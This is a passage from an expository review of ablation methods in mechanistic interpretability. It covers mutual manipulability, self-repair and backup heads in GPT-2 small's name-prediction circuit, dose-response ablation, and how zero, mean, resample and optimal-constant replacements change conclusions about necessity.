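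But two tasks can show a double dissociation even when neither has a part of its own. In the invented adder, suppose a second damaged transistor holds the carry out of the twos column at 0. Then 2 + 2 gives 0 while 1 + 1 still gives 2, so Space Invaders fails and Donkey Kong starts. Damage to the two transistors doubly dissociates the games, yet both transistors belong to one adder and do the same kind of work. *Systemic neuropsychology* makes a similar point about brains, citing earlier work in which double dissociations arose in artificial networks without separate modules.

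### What a mechanism includes

In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich define a mechanism as a collection of entities whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for some phenomenon. By this standard, a list of necessary transistors is a very incomplete explanation. Explaining how the chip adds would mean describing how it reads an instruction from memory and decodes it, how this switches on the arithmetic unit, and how the unit adds the contents of two registers and stores the result. None of these steps can be inferred from the counts of failed games.

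In 2007, Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability for deciding which parts belong in an explanation. Changing the part's activity must change what the whole does, and vice versa. Ablation tests only whether changing the part changes the whole. For example, the roundworm *C. elegans* backs away when something touches its head. A neuron called ALML would pass the full test if silencing it stopped the worm from reversing, and if touching the worm's head made the neuron fire.

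Baumgartner, Gebharter and Casini objected that the second half is incoherent. An experimenter can't change a whole and then watch this cause a change in its parts, because changing the whole already consists in changing some of them. Craver and colleagues reply that the experimenter really intervenes on the input, such as the touch on the head, and they restate the test as three experiments:

1. Supply the input while blocking the part. The output changes or disappears.
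2. Activate the part directly. The output appears.
3. Supply the input and record from the part. The part becomes active as the output appears.

The activity must also be of the same kind and roughly the same size across the experiments. Touching the worm makes the neuron ALML fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill the neuron. But touch never stimulates ALML that strongly, so the neuron's death isn't evidence about how the worm responds to touch.

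All three experiments have counterparts in neural networks: noising a component, denoising it, and recording its activations on ordinary inputs. The matching condition is easy to overlook. When Feucht and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards a chosen sum, they had to scale its waves to ten times their natural size. Steering at that strength does not meet the condition, although the model may well use those waves.

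A part that passes the whole test lies on the causal path from input to output, but a part that fails may still belong to the mechanism. Craver and colleagues give the example of a person who loses a kidney and can usually regulate the blood as before, because the other kidney takes over. Another example is a bicycle's bottom bracket, the fixed housing in which the pedal spindle turns. Pedalling is useless without it, but nobody can drive the bicycle by activating it. Even passing the test establishes only that a part is relevant. It doesn't show how the relevant parts work together, which Jonas and Kording's lesions also failed to show.

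### Mechanistic explanation of neural networks

In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner apply this tradition to language models. They call ablation the simplest kind of intervention, and prefer it to merely decoding information from a network's activations. By analogy, someone with the right equipment could work out from the ripples in a pond which block letters had fallen in, but this wouldn't show that the pond represents the word they spell. On the account they adopt, a pattern of activity represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, affects behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can sometimes be wrong. A drop in performance after an ablation is evidence mainly for the second requirement, and only if the drop isn't a side effect of pushing the network into unfamiliar states.

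In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that no single method is enough. They recommend a coordinated strategy from the life sciences, in which researchers break a behaviour into simpler functions, locate the parts that carry out each one, and try to rebuild the system from what they have learned.

Their main example is work by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The researchers found neurons that respond to curves and traced the connections back through five layers. In this circuit of about 50,000 weights, simple edge detectors feed line detectors, which feed curve detectors. To check whether the neurons detected curves in general, and not just a few familiar curved objects, the researchers tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fills. They then set the weights of a new network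 by hand according to their explanation, and its neurons responded to images much as the originals did.

Rebuilding the network by hand is a much harder test than ablation. The researchers could not have chosen the weights from a list of necessary neurons alone, so the hand-built network could easily have failed. Its success still doesn't prove that the explanation is unique, since different algorithms can produce the same responses, as the work on modular addition showed.

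### "Necessary and sufficient" in biology

Biologists have argued over the same vocabulary. An editorial in Nature (2018) reports that the phrase "necessary and sufficient" appears in about 3,500 papers a year across genetics, cell biology and neuroscience. It discusses a complaint by Motojiro and Motoyuki Yoshihara that biologists misuse the phrase. In logic, having four equal sides and four equal angles is necessary and sufficient for a polygon to be a square, so the two always go together. A gene and a process need not always go together, even if the gene triggers the process in one experiment and its loss stops the process in another. The Yoshiharas prefer the words "indispensable" and "inducing". *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons* (The Neurocritic, 2018) reports that they count only three "command neurons" (neurons that trigger a whole behaviour) that meet the strict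 standard. There is one each in the lobster, the sea slug *Aplysia* and the fruit fly.

Anderson and Sternberg reply that geneticists use the phrase as shorthand for the results of two experiments, one that removes a gene's function and one that adds to it. Nobody who calls a gene sufficient thinks it would work alone in a test tube. That seems right as a defence of the wording, but they concede a problem when researchers manipulate groups of neurons. Some neurons may produce the effect of silencing the group and others the effect of activating it, so perhaps no single neuron is both necessary and sufficient. The same could be true of the components within a layer or a large set of attention heads.

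Grace Lindsay's essay in The Transmitter, *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study…*, argues that a complex behaviour depends on many conditions that are sufficient only together, and that neuroscientists almost never know all of them. Two laboratories with slightly different set-ups can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same brain region. Lindsay wants researchers to keep perturbing brains, but to use the results to build models of the whole process.

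### Lesioned brains and ablated networks

Anderson and Sternberg describe tests of necessity and sufficiency as "a critical first step, not a solution". The step matters because much of the activity in a living system is a by-product. Researchers who studied the body's daily clock spent years on genes and proteins that rose and fell with the clock but did not drive it. Progress came when Konopka and Benzer found mutations that changed the clock itself. Jonas and Kording's lesions also narrowed the search, because an engineer looking for the circuits that start Donkey Kong could begin with the transistors whose removal keeps the game from starting.

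Results from brains and chips do not transfer directly to neural networks. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski objected in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* that brains, unlike microprocessors, have many circuits that can stand in for one another, and that they change as they learn. Artificial networks share some of this redundancy. Millière and Buckner note that random damage usually makes their performance decline gradually, whereas removing any one of 44% of the chip's transistors stopped all three games. If a network still works after losing one component, that is therefore weaker evidence that the component was unused than the same result would be in the chip.

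A brain can also reorganise after an injury. An animal may need days or weeks to recover from surgery, which gives other areas time to compensate. Anderson and Sternberg cite studies in which behaviour changed when a structure was switched off quickly and reversibly, but not when the same structure was permanently destroyed. Ablating a network component for one run leaves the weights fixed, so the network cannot learn to compensate. Other components may still respond differently during that run, but only in ways the existing weights allow.

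An ablated network has no time to adapt. This removes one source of false negatives but makes false positives more likely, because later layers can't adjust to unfamiliar input. Retraining the network after the ablation would be closer to a slow recovery from surgery, but it would answer the different question of whether a network can learn the task without the component.

Experiments on networks also have practical advantages. Kästner and Crook point out that researchers know every weight, can make any intervention precisely, and have full access to its effects. Researchers can also undo an ablation exactly and repeat the same input with a different replacement, which surgeons cannot do with a brain.

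## Name prediction in GPT-2 small: components that are used but can be replaced

The best-studied case of self-repair, in which other components partly make up for an ablated one, is in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Removing the three heads that contribute most directly to this prediction hardly weakens it. This does not mean that the heads are unused, and researchers still disagree about why removing them has so little effect.

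### The circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, call the task indirect object identification. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one. Across 100,000 prompts, the score averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

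A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues propose that a circuit of 26 attention heads does this.

| Type of head | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the word after its first occurrence |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
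| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end of the prompt, turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Contribute to the answer mainly when the name movers are gone |

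"Interpretability in the Wild" found these heads by working backwards from the logits with path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes, such as the direct route to the logits. The replacement values came from similar sentences with three unrelated names, where no name repeats.

To test whether name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues also passed the early representation of a name through each name mover's weights. The same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

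They also changed what the S-inhibition heads pass on. These heads carry two signals about the repeated name, one for its position and one for its identity. When the researchers patched in altered signals, the score was close to

2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity

where each signal is 1 if it is the original and −1 if it is inverted. Inverting both gave a score of −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". A general disruption would not produce such a specific reversal.

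### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues then mean-ablated all three name movers at once, and the score fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching on the ablated model, other heads now supplied the answer. They chose the eight with the largest direct effects, excluding heads in other groups, and called them backup name movers. The two negative name movers now pushed the output away from the right answer less than before, and one of them, head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from 0), even pushed it towards the right answer.

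The intact model does use the name movers, since path patching shows that they raise the score directly. It also uses its MLPs but can partly replace them. The model still did the task well when the researchers removed any single MLP after the first, but could not do it at all when they removed all of those MLPs together.

"Backup" is a loose label for the eight heads. Four behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names, one attends more to "John", and one attends to the second "John" and has a negative effect. Two of the eight, heads 9.0 and 9.7, run in parallel with two of the name movers and before the third, so removing the name movers can't change the input or output of these two heads. They qualified as backups because of the size of their direct effect after the removal, which does not show that they respond to the removal.

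### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The backups showed that a circuit can reproduce a behaviour and still leave out components that matter. Wang and colleagues therefore set three tests. Let F(C) be the average score when everything outside circuit C is mean-ablated, and let M be the whole model.

**Faithfulness** requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The difference was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's score.

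**Completeness** requires |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| to be small for every set K of heads in the circuit. Suppose a model has two routes to the answer and either is enough. A circuit with only one of them is faithful but incomplete, because removing that route from both the circuit and the model breaks the circuit but not the model.

Minimality requires that, for each head v in the circuit C, there is some set K of other heads such that removing v changes F once K is gone. The size of the change is |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|. This tests whether v is necessary while allowing for heads in K that can replace it.

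A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. The circuit stayed close to the model when they removed random sets or whole types of head. But a search for the worst case found sets where the circuit's and model's scores differed by 3.09, or 87% of the original score, so the circuit is incomplete. Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the score by little more than 1% of its original value.

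A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads shows why faithfulness is not enough. It differed from the model by only 0.1, less than the full circuit did. But removing whole types of head from both showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, because the model kept working when the circuit failed.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for compensation, although it may still have contributed in GPT-2.

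They tested a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each layer, they compared the direct effect with the total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than the direct effect suggests, although it might be expected to do at least as much because it can also disrupt later layers.

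Later layers made up some of the loss. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. They also found that late MLPs normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, and lower it less when an earlier layer that raises it is ablated. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from MLPs lowering the logit less.

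### Several causes of repair

Factual prompts and whole-layer ablations might be special cases. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single heads in several families of models on ordinary text, using a million tokens in the case of Pythia-1B. They defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

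If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's own contribution, so ablating the head raised the correct logit.

One cause is the normalisation step before the logits, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains is scaled up:

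change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, less than half the 0.5 it contributed, even if no other component changes its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat this figure as a rough guide.

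Another cause is what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but different neurons did so on different prompts. For the head they studied most closely, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

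They also suggest, more speculatively, that several heads may be able to do the same job, with a later head doing it if an earlier one has not. In support, they report that GPT-2's backup heads also move names in ordinary text, with nothing ablated. But previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be repaired, so the idea cannot apply to every head. They conclude that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

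### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that later components respond to an earlier component all the time, and that ablating the earlier component makes this response visible but doesn't switch anything on.

Four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, were asked whether short factual statements were true. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict.

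Most ablation studies compare only "present" with "absent", but Ahmad and colleagues varied the core's activity in steps. Let a be a core neuron's value on one statement, a′ its value on the partner, m the average of the two, and v the value that the experimenter puts in. The dose is

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the model intact, a dose of 0 sets the neuron to the midpoint between its original value and the partner's, and a dose of −1 sets it to the partner's value. For example, if the neuron's value is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, a dose of 0 replaces 6 with 4.

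Every ordinary ablation also applies a dose, but the experimenter doesn't choose its size. In the same example, zero ablation applies a dose of −2, which is beyond either natural value. If another pair has values of 4.2 and 3.8, and the dataset average is 5, mean ablation applies a dose of +5. Mean ablation reached doses as large as 5.1 in the experiments, so the strength of the same procedure can vary from mild to extreme between prompts.

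At each dose, they measured how much 81 later units contributed to the verdict. Most of these units were single neurons. To measure a unit's contribution, E, they replaced its activity with its activity on the partner statement, under a matching dose, and recorded how much the model's preference for the right verdict fell. A positive contribution supports the verdict and a negative one opposes it. A backup that switches on when the core fails should stay flat over some range of doses and then rise. The units instead followed, approximately,

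E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes regardless of the core, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay. One counterweight in the Qwen model has own = −1.79 and γ = −1.16:

| Dose to the core | Contribution of the later neuron |
|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | −2.95 |
| 0 (midpoint) | −1.79 |
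| −1 (partner's value) | −0.63 |

This neuron's contribution opposes the verdict at every dose in the table, but less strongly when the core's signal is weaker. Reducing the dose from 1 to 0 raises the contribution by 1.16. Someone running an ordinary ablation study would count this weaker opposition as repair.

Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The statistical test identified units that respond to the core, but did not check whether the response was linear. Ahmad and colleagues tested that on two intermediate doses they had held out. The fitted lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at those doses, depending on the model, but a slightly curved fit predicted the same points better. The data therefore support a smooth, nearly linear response more than an exactly linear one, and they count against a sudden switch in these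 units.

### The dose law in GPT-2 small

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the name-prediction circuit, whose heads other researchers had already identified. They varied two of the three name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The steepest slope was −0.89, seven times the next largest, and belonged to head 10.7, the negative name mover whose opposition vanished in the original ablation.

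Head 11.10, the other negative name mover, had a curved response that became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled 10.7. The last two, 10.1 and 10.6, had no detectable slope, although they are among the four backups that most resemble name movers and so are among the most plausible stand-ins. The experiment does not exactly repeat the original ablation, because it left the third name mover, 10.0, free to vary.

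"Release of an opposition" describes head 10.7 well but the backup heads less well. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the name movers raised the backups' direct contribution to the score from 0.57 to 1.68. The backups were therefore already helping the right answer in the intact model, so they had no net opposition to release. The increase still agrees with the claim that the response is a matter of degree.

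The dose law does not account for normalisation, which remains a separate cause of self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked, far below the estimate of Rushing and Nanda. But they replaced the core's value with another natural or exaggerated value, which need not shorten the residual stream as deletion does, and they say their result does not carry over to deletion. The dose law describes the responses of many later heads and neurons well, and it covers both anti-erasure and some backup behaviour, but it does not show that all self-repair has one cause.

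The tests covered a one-word verdict in four models and one name task in a fifth. The law holds only between the core's two natural values, and beyond them the response usually levels off. In the four larger models, Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the share of counterweights among them may not be typical. They accept that a component could have almost no link to the core in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

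### Causes that fail the counterfactual test

Philosophers knew about these problems long before researchers began ablating neural networks. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability researchers have adopted the counterfactual theory of causation, associated with David Lewis, without allowing for its known difficulties. In the simplest version of that theory, C causes E if E would not have happened without C, and ablation tests this condition.

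The test fails under overdetermination, where each of two causes is enough for the effect, like the two inputs of an OR gate when both are 1. It also fails under preemption, where one cause produces the effect before another can. If two children throw stones at a bottle and the first stone breaks it, the first child broke the bottle, even though the second stone would have broken it a moment later. A backup head that did nothing until the name movers were removed would be like the second stone. GPT-2's backups already contribute while the name movers are intact, so the model has some overdetermination as well.

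Lewis responded by defining causation as a chain of dependences from cause to effect. But such a chain does not guarantee that the last event depends on the first. Mueller gives an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, yet would also have survived if the boulder had never moved.

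A component can raise the answer's logit directly while also causing a later component to lower it. If the two effects cancel, ablating the first component does not change the logit, even though both effects are real. Showing that one component affects a second, and that the second affects the output, is therefore not enough to infer that the first affects the output. Wang and colleagues instead measured how each route changed the final score.

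If B depends on A and the output depends on B, then the output also depends on A when B lies on every path from A to the output and A can set B to any of its possible values. Mueller expects single neurons and heads to rarely meet both conditions, because a transformer has so many parallel paths.

Looking only at the output also has a drawback, because it can miss intermediate steps. In Pythia 70M, a small language model, a previously found circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a feature for "next in sequence" with nothing feeding into it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activity as the target instead of the model's answer. This revealed the missing steps that explain how the model recognises a sequence: features for particular numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. But including every such local dependence would make the circuit too large to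 understand.

### Ablating again after the name movers are gone

Gong and colleagues propose a more direct way to find stand-ins: remove the known components first, then ablate each remaining component and see whether it now matters more. For a removed set S and a candidate u, their score is

score(u) = effect of ablating u after removing S − effect of ablating u in the intact model

where "effect" is the size of the change in the model's output distribution. They prove that no measurement of single components in the intact model can replace this comparison in every case. An example shows why. Suppose the output is

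p + b − pb

and the intact model has p = b = 1. A third component, n, is also 1 but has no effect on anything.

| Components ablated | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| b | 1 |
| n | 1 |
| p | 1 |
| p and b | 0 |
| p and n | 1 |

In the intact model, b and n have the same activity and the same ablation effect. A small change to b also has no effect, because the output's sensitivity to b is 1 − p = 0. b differs from n only after p is removed. A second proposition shows that the change in u's effect contains all the interactions between u and the removed set, including those that involve several removed components at once, so the experimenter does not have to test every combination.

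Gong and colleagues tried the method on GPT-2 small by removing the three name movers and ranking the other 141 heads. They measured success by the probability that a documented backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Ranking method | Chance of ranking a backup higher |
|---|---|
| Ablating single heads in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best method using only the intact model | 0.665 |
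| Best method using only the ablated model | 0.767 |
| Comparing the two | 0.941 |

The result depends on which heads are removed, so general disruption is unlikely to explain it. Gong and colleagues found 16 other sets of three heads at similar depths whose removal did similar damage, but the figure averaged only 0.40 when these were removed instead.

They also tested whether the backups' response protects the answer. On their prompts, removing the name movers lowered the score from 2.57 to 2.29, and holding the documented backups at their intact outputs lowered it by a further 0.57. The response therefore matters, but a score of about 1.7 remained, so the backups account for only part of the model's resilience. Head 10.7 is an obvious candidate for some of the rest. The method is badly suited to finding such a head, because a component that stops opposing the answer has less effect after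 the removal, and the method therefore gives it a low or negative score.

Adding the eight top-ranked heads to a circuit without backups reduced its incompleteness on one test from 0.47 to 0.24. Choosing heads only by their effect in the ablated model reduced it further, to 0.18, but removing those heads had quite different effects from removing the documented backups. A circuit can therefore score well on completeness even when it includes the wrong heads.

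The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests, higher-ranked heads tended to contribute more to the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Researchers also have to supply the primary components, so the method can't reveal a backup for a mechanism that nobody has found.

### A search that found no strong backup

Some components do seem to lack replacements. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) examines how GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, choose between living and non-living nouns. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" by one like "storm".

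Punzo and colleagues ranked the connections between components by estimated importance and removed the top 20. Less than a tenth of the behaviour survived in every model, and removing other groups of 20 did not do comparable damage. They then looked for backups by deleting either these 20 connections or the whole circuit and repeating the search on what remained. Neither search found a strong backup circuit.

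The researchers looked for a replacement and did not find one, which is stronger evidence of necessity than the drop alone. Their search relied on an approximate ranking and a single type of sentence, so a backup could still exist for other sentences. The core's position may also explain the result. One of the most important connections in each model runs from the input to the first MLP, where information about the verb enters the computation, and later components can't easily replace information that never reaches them. In the name task, the first MLP was also the only MLP whose removal on its own stopped GPT-2 small from doing the task well.

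## How the choice of replacement changes the verdict

A failed search for backups strengthens a claim that a component is necessary, but the claim still depends on what the experimenter replaced the component with. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found 12 neurons that a language model seemed to need under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. Researchers disagree about which result to trust in such cases, and some think the two methods test different things.

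### Twelve neurons, two verdicts

Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz scored the model by its margin, the logit of the right letter minus the logit of the wrong one. Yavuz chose 12 neurons from two layers because zero ablation of them had strong effects, then tried other replacements on the same neurons.

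| Neurons | Replacement | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 12 chosen | Zero | 27% |
| 12 chosen | Average over other capital questions | 0% |
| 12 chosen | Value from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| 12 chosen | Value from a question with the other correct letter | −1% (a slight rise) |
| 12 random | Zero | 0% |

The group of 12 neurons had passed several common checks. Zeroing random neurons had no effect. Yavuz measured the effect of all 4,096 subsets of the group for every question, and each was almost exactly the sum of its neurons' separate effects. Zeroing the group on ten new questions lowered the margin by 24%.

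The two methods disagree because the neurons' activity hardly changes from question to question. A typical neuron had a magnitude of about 2.5 and strayed from its average by only 0.12. Replacing its value with the average, or with its value on another question, therefore changed it very little, whereas replacing it with zero removed a steady signal that the answer depended on. Nothing suggests that these neurons carry information about Paris in particular. They may still carry information that all the questions share, such as that the answer should be a letter, because values from other capital questions would preserve it.

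### A constant that the next layer relies on

These neurons resemble the imaginary component that always outputs 5. As a numerical example of the damage, suppose a component always outputs c = 10, and the next layer computes ReLU(x + c − 10), where x comes from elsewhere in the network. While c is 10, the layer passes on any positive x.

| x | Intact output | Zero ablation | Mean or resample ablation |
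|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 12 | 12 | 2 | 12 |

Suppose a component always outputs c = 10, and the next layer computes ReLU(x + c − 10), where x comes from elsewhere in the network. Zero ablation sets c to 0, so the layer outputs 0 for every x up to 10, although all the information is in x. An engineer could safely delete the component by also deleting the "− 10" from the next layer.

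Both replacements can also give the same verdict. In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" (Scar). For neurons chosen by their zero-ablation effect in Qwen3-1.7B, setting them to zero lowered the margin by a median of 131%, and giving them values from an unrelated question lowered it by 137%. A fall of more than 100% means that the model scores the wrong answer above the right one. Unlike the values of the first group, these neurons' values matter to the particular question.

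Yavuz used activation patching to choose 12 neurons for each two-step question. In one example, the patched values came from "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Across three models, patching all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba" in this example) in 28 of 32 cases, and patching random neurons never did. But values from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the right answer's margin by 85% to 92%, so part of the effect is a general disruption of the right answer.

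Changing the answer rarely required the full group. One to eight neurons were enough, and in 17 of the 28 cases, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could change it. Such alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases with an original margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, but the pattern makes sense because a smaller change is enough to overturn a narrow margin. How necessary a neuron appears therefore depends partly on how confident the model was in its original answer.

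### What each replacement tests

If performance falls, each replacement supports a different claim of necessity, provided that the new value does no damage of its own.

| Replacement | Claim that a fall in performance supports |
|---|---|
| Zero | The network needs the component's output, including any constant part |
| Mean | The network needs the output to vary around its average |
| Resample | The network needs the output to fit the current input |
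| Value from a chosen prompt | The network needs whatever differs between the two prompts |
| Best possible constant | No constant would serve the network as well |

*Causal Scrubbing*, Redwood Research's 2022 proposal for testing whole hypotheses about a network, makes an influential argument for resampling. When researchers say that a component doesn't matter, they usually mean that its output carries no information relevant to the task, although later layers may rely on the output staying in its usual range. The stronger claim, that nothing uses the output, is rarely true, because replacing the output with enormous numbers would wreck almost any network. Resampling tests the weaker claim directly, because over many inputs the new values have the same distribution as the old ones but no connection with the input being processed.

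Two of Redwood Research's three objections to zero and mean ablation are that they put the network into unfamiliar states for no principled reason and that their effect on performance is unpredictable. Suppose a model that estimates house prices happens to guess higher when an irrelevant component is set to its average. Mean ablation will then seem to hurt performance on houses the model overvalues and improve it on houses the model undervalues.

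The remaining objection to zero and mean ablation is that they remove variation the network may use. Suppose a model trained with dropout has learned to use component B whenever component A outputs zero. Zeroing A activates B, so the model still answers correctly and A looks unused. Resampling A gives the model a wrong value that it still relies on, so its answer gets worse. The model therefore does use A, as resampling indicates, although it can manage without A, as zero ablation indicates. The same distinction arose with the name movers in GPT-2 small.

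### The replacement as part of the task

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) argue in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that often no replacement is clearly correct, because the choice partly defines the task. In the name-prediction prompts, the next word is always a name. Mean ablation over similar prompts preserves the information that leads GPT-2 to predict a name, so the circuit only has to choose the right one. Zero ablation removes that information, so the circuit must also include the components that supply it. A researcher who wants to explain the whole behaviour therefore has a good reason to use zero ablation.

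They demonstrate this on tiny transformers whose algorithms are known exactly, because a compiler wrote the weights from a program. One of them computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Its attention head uses one of its connections only to get each token's position. Positions are the same for every input, as in the constant-output example, so the connection is unnecessary under resampling, but zero ablation erases the positions and so makes the connection necessary.

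An earlier comparison of three automatic methods for finding circuits gave misleading results because it mixed two kinds of replacement. The methods used resampling or an approximation to it, but the researchers scored them against the connections needed under zero ablation, and all three seemed to miss some. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the connections needed under resampling, all three could recover the circuit perfectly.

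This reply defends zero ablation only as a test of whether the network needs an output. Redwood Research's objection still applies when zero ablation is used to show that a component carries particular information, such as which city is the capital of France.

### The least harmful constant

Resampling has a weakness too, because it can pass later layers information about the wrong input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson) calls any harm done by the replacement value itself "spoofing", and separates it from the loss of the component's information about the actual input.

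To minimize spoofing, optimal ablation replaces the component with the constant that does the least damage. Let g(a) be the average loss when the component is fixed at the value a, with loss measured as the distance from the intact model's predictions. The optimal constant a* minimizes g(a), and g(a*) is the component's importance.

No replacement that ignores the current input can do less damage than this:

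1. If the replacement is a constant, such as zero or the mean, its damage is g at that constant, which is at least g(a*).
2. If the replacement is random, as in resampling, its damage is the average of g over the values drawn.
3. An average of numbers that are all at least g(a*) is itself at least g(a*).

All these replacements delete all the information the component carried about the input. If one does more damage than a*, the excess must come from spoofing.

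Two invented networks show how the methods can differ. The first outputs c, which is 9 or 11 with equal probability. The second outputs c², where c is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The table gives the average squared error after each replacement.

| Replacement | Output c (9 or 11) | Output c² (c is −1 or 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 101 | 1 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Resample | 2 | 0 |
| Optimal constant | 1 (using 10) | 0 (using 1 or −1) |

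Without information about c, the first network can't avoid an error of 1. Resampling doubles that error because half the time it supplies a value that is wrong by 2. Zero ablation makes the component look a hundred times more important than it is. The second network always outputs 1, so it doesn't need information about c, but mean ablation still causes an error by replacing c with 0.

Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the name-prediction task. Their benchmark was patching in activations from a matched prompt with three unrelated names. Little else in the sentence changes, so this should cause fewer conflicts in later layers.

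| Replacement | Optimal-ablation damage as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with matched-prompt patching |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, spoofing therefore caused about 89% of the damage from zero ablation, 67% from mean ablation and 82% from resampling. Resampling, the method Redwood Research prefers, caused more spoofing than mean ablation. Each value it substitutes is realistic on its own but can still be inconsistent with the rest of the network.

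Li and Janson also searched for circuits as small as the one researchers had found by hand for this task. When they ablated everything outside the circuit with optimal constants, the best circuit had 29% less loss than the hand-found one. With the other replacements, even smaller circuits had 84% to 85% less. Li and Janson take this as support for their method, because the hand-found circuit presumably contains the important components. The argument is reasonable but partly circular, because it relies on the hand-found circuit to evaluate a method that is meant to evaluate that circuit. The hand-found circuit is also known to be incomplete.

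Optimal ablation doesn't entirely remove spoofing, because any value a component can take may convey information to later layers. Like the mean, the constant preserves whatever the task's prompts have in common, because it is fitted to them. When researchers fit many constants at once to test a circuit, some of the performance they attribute to the circuit could come from the fitting. The method also takes a lot of compute, since the best constants change with every candidate circuit, which rules out some standard search procedures.

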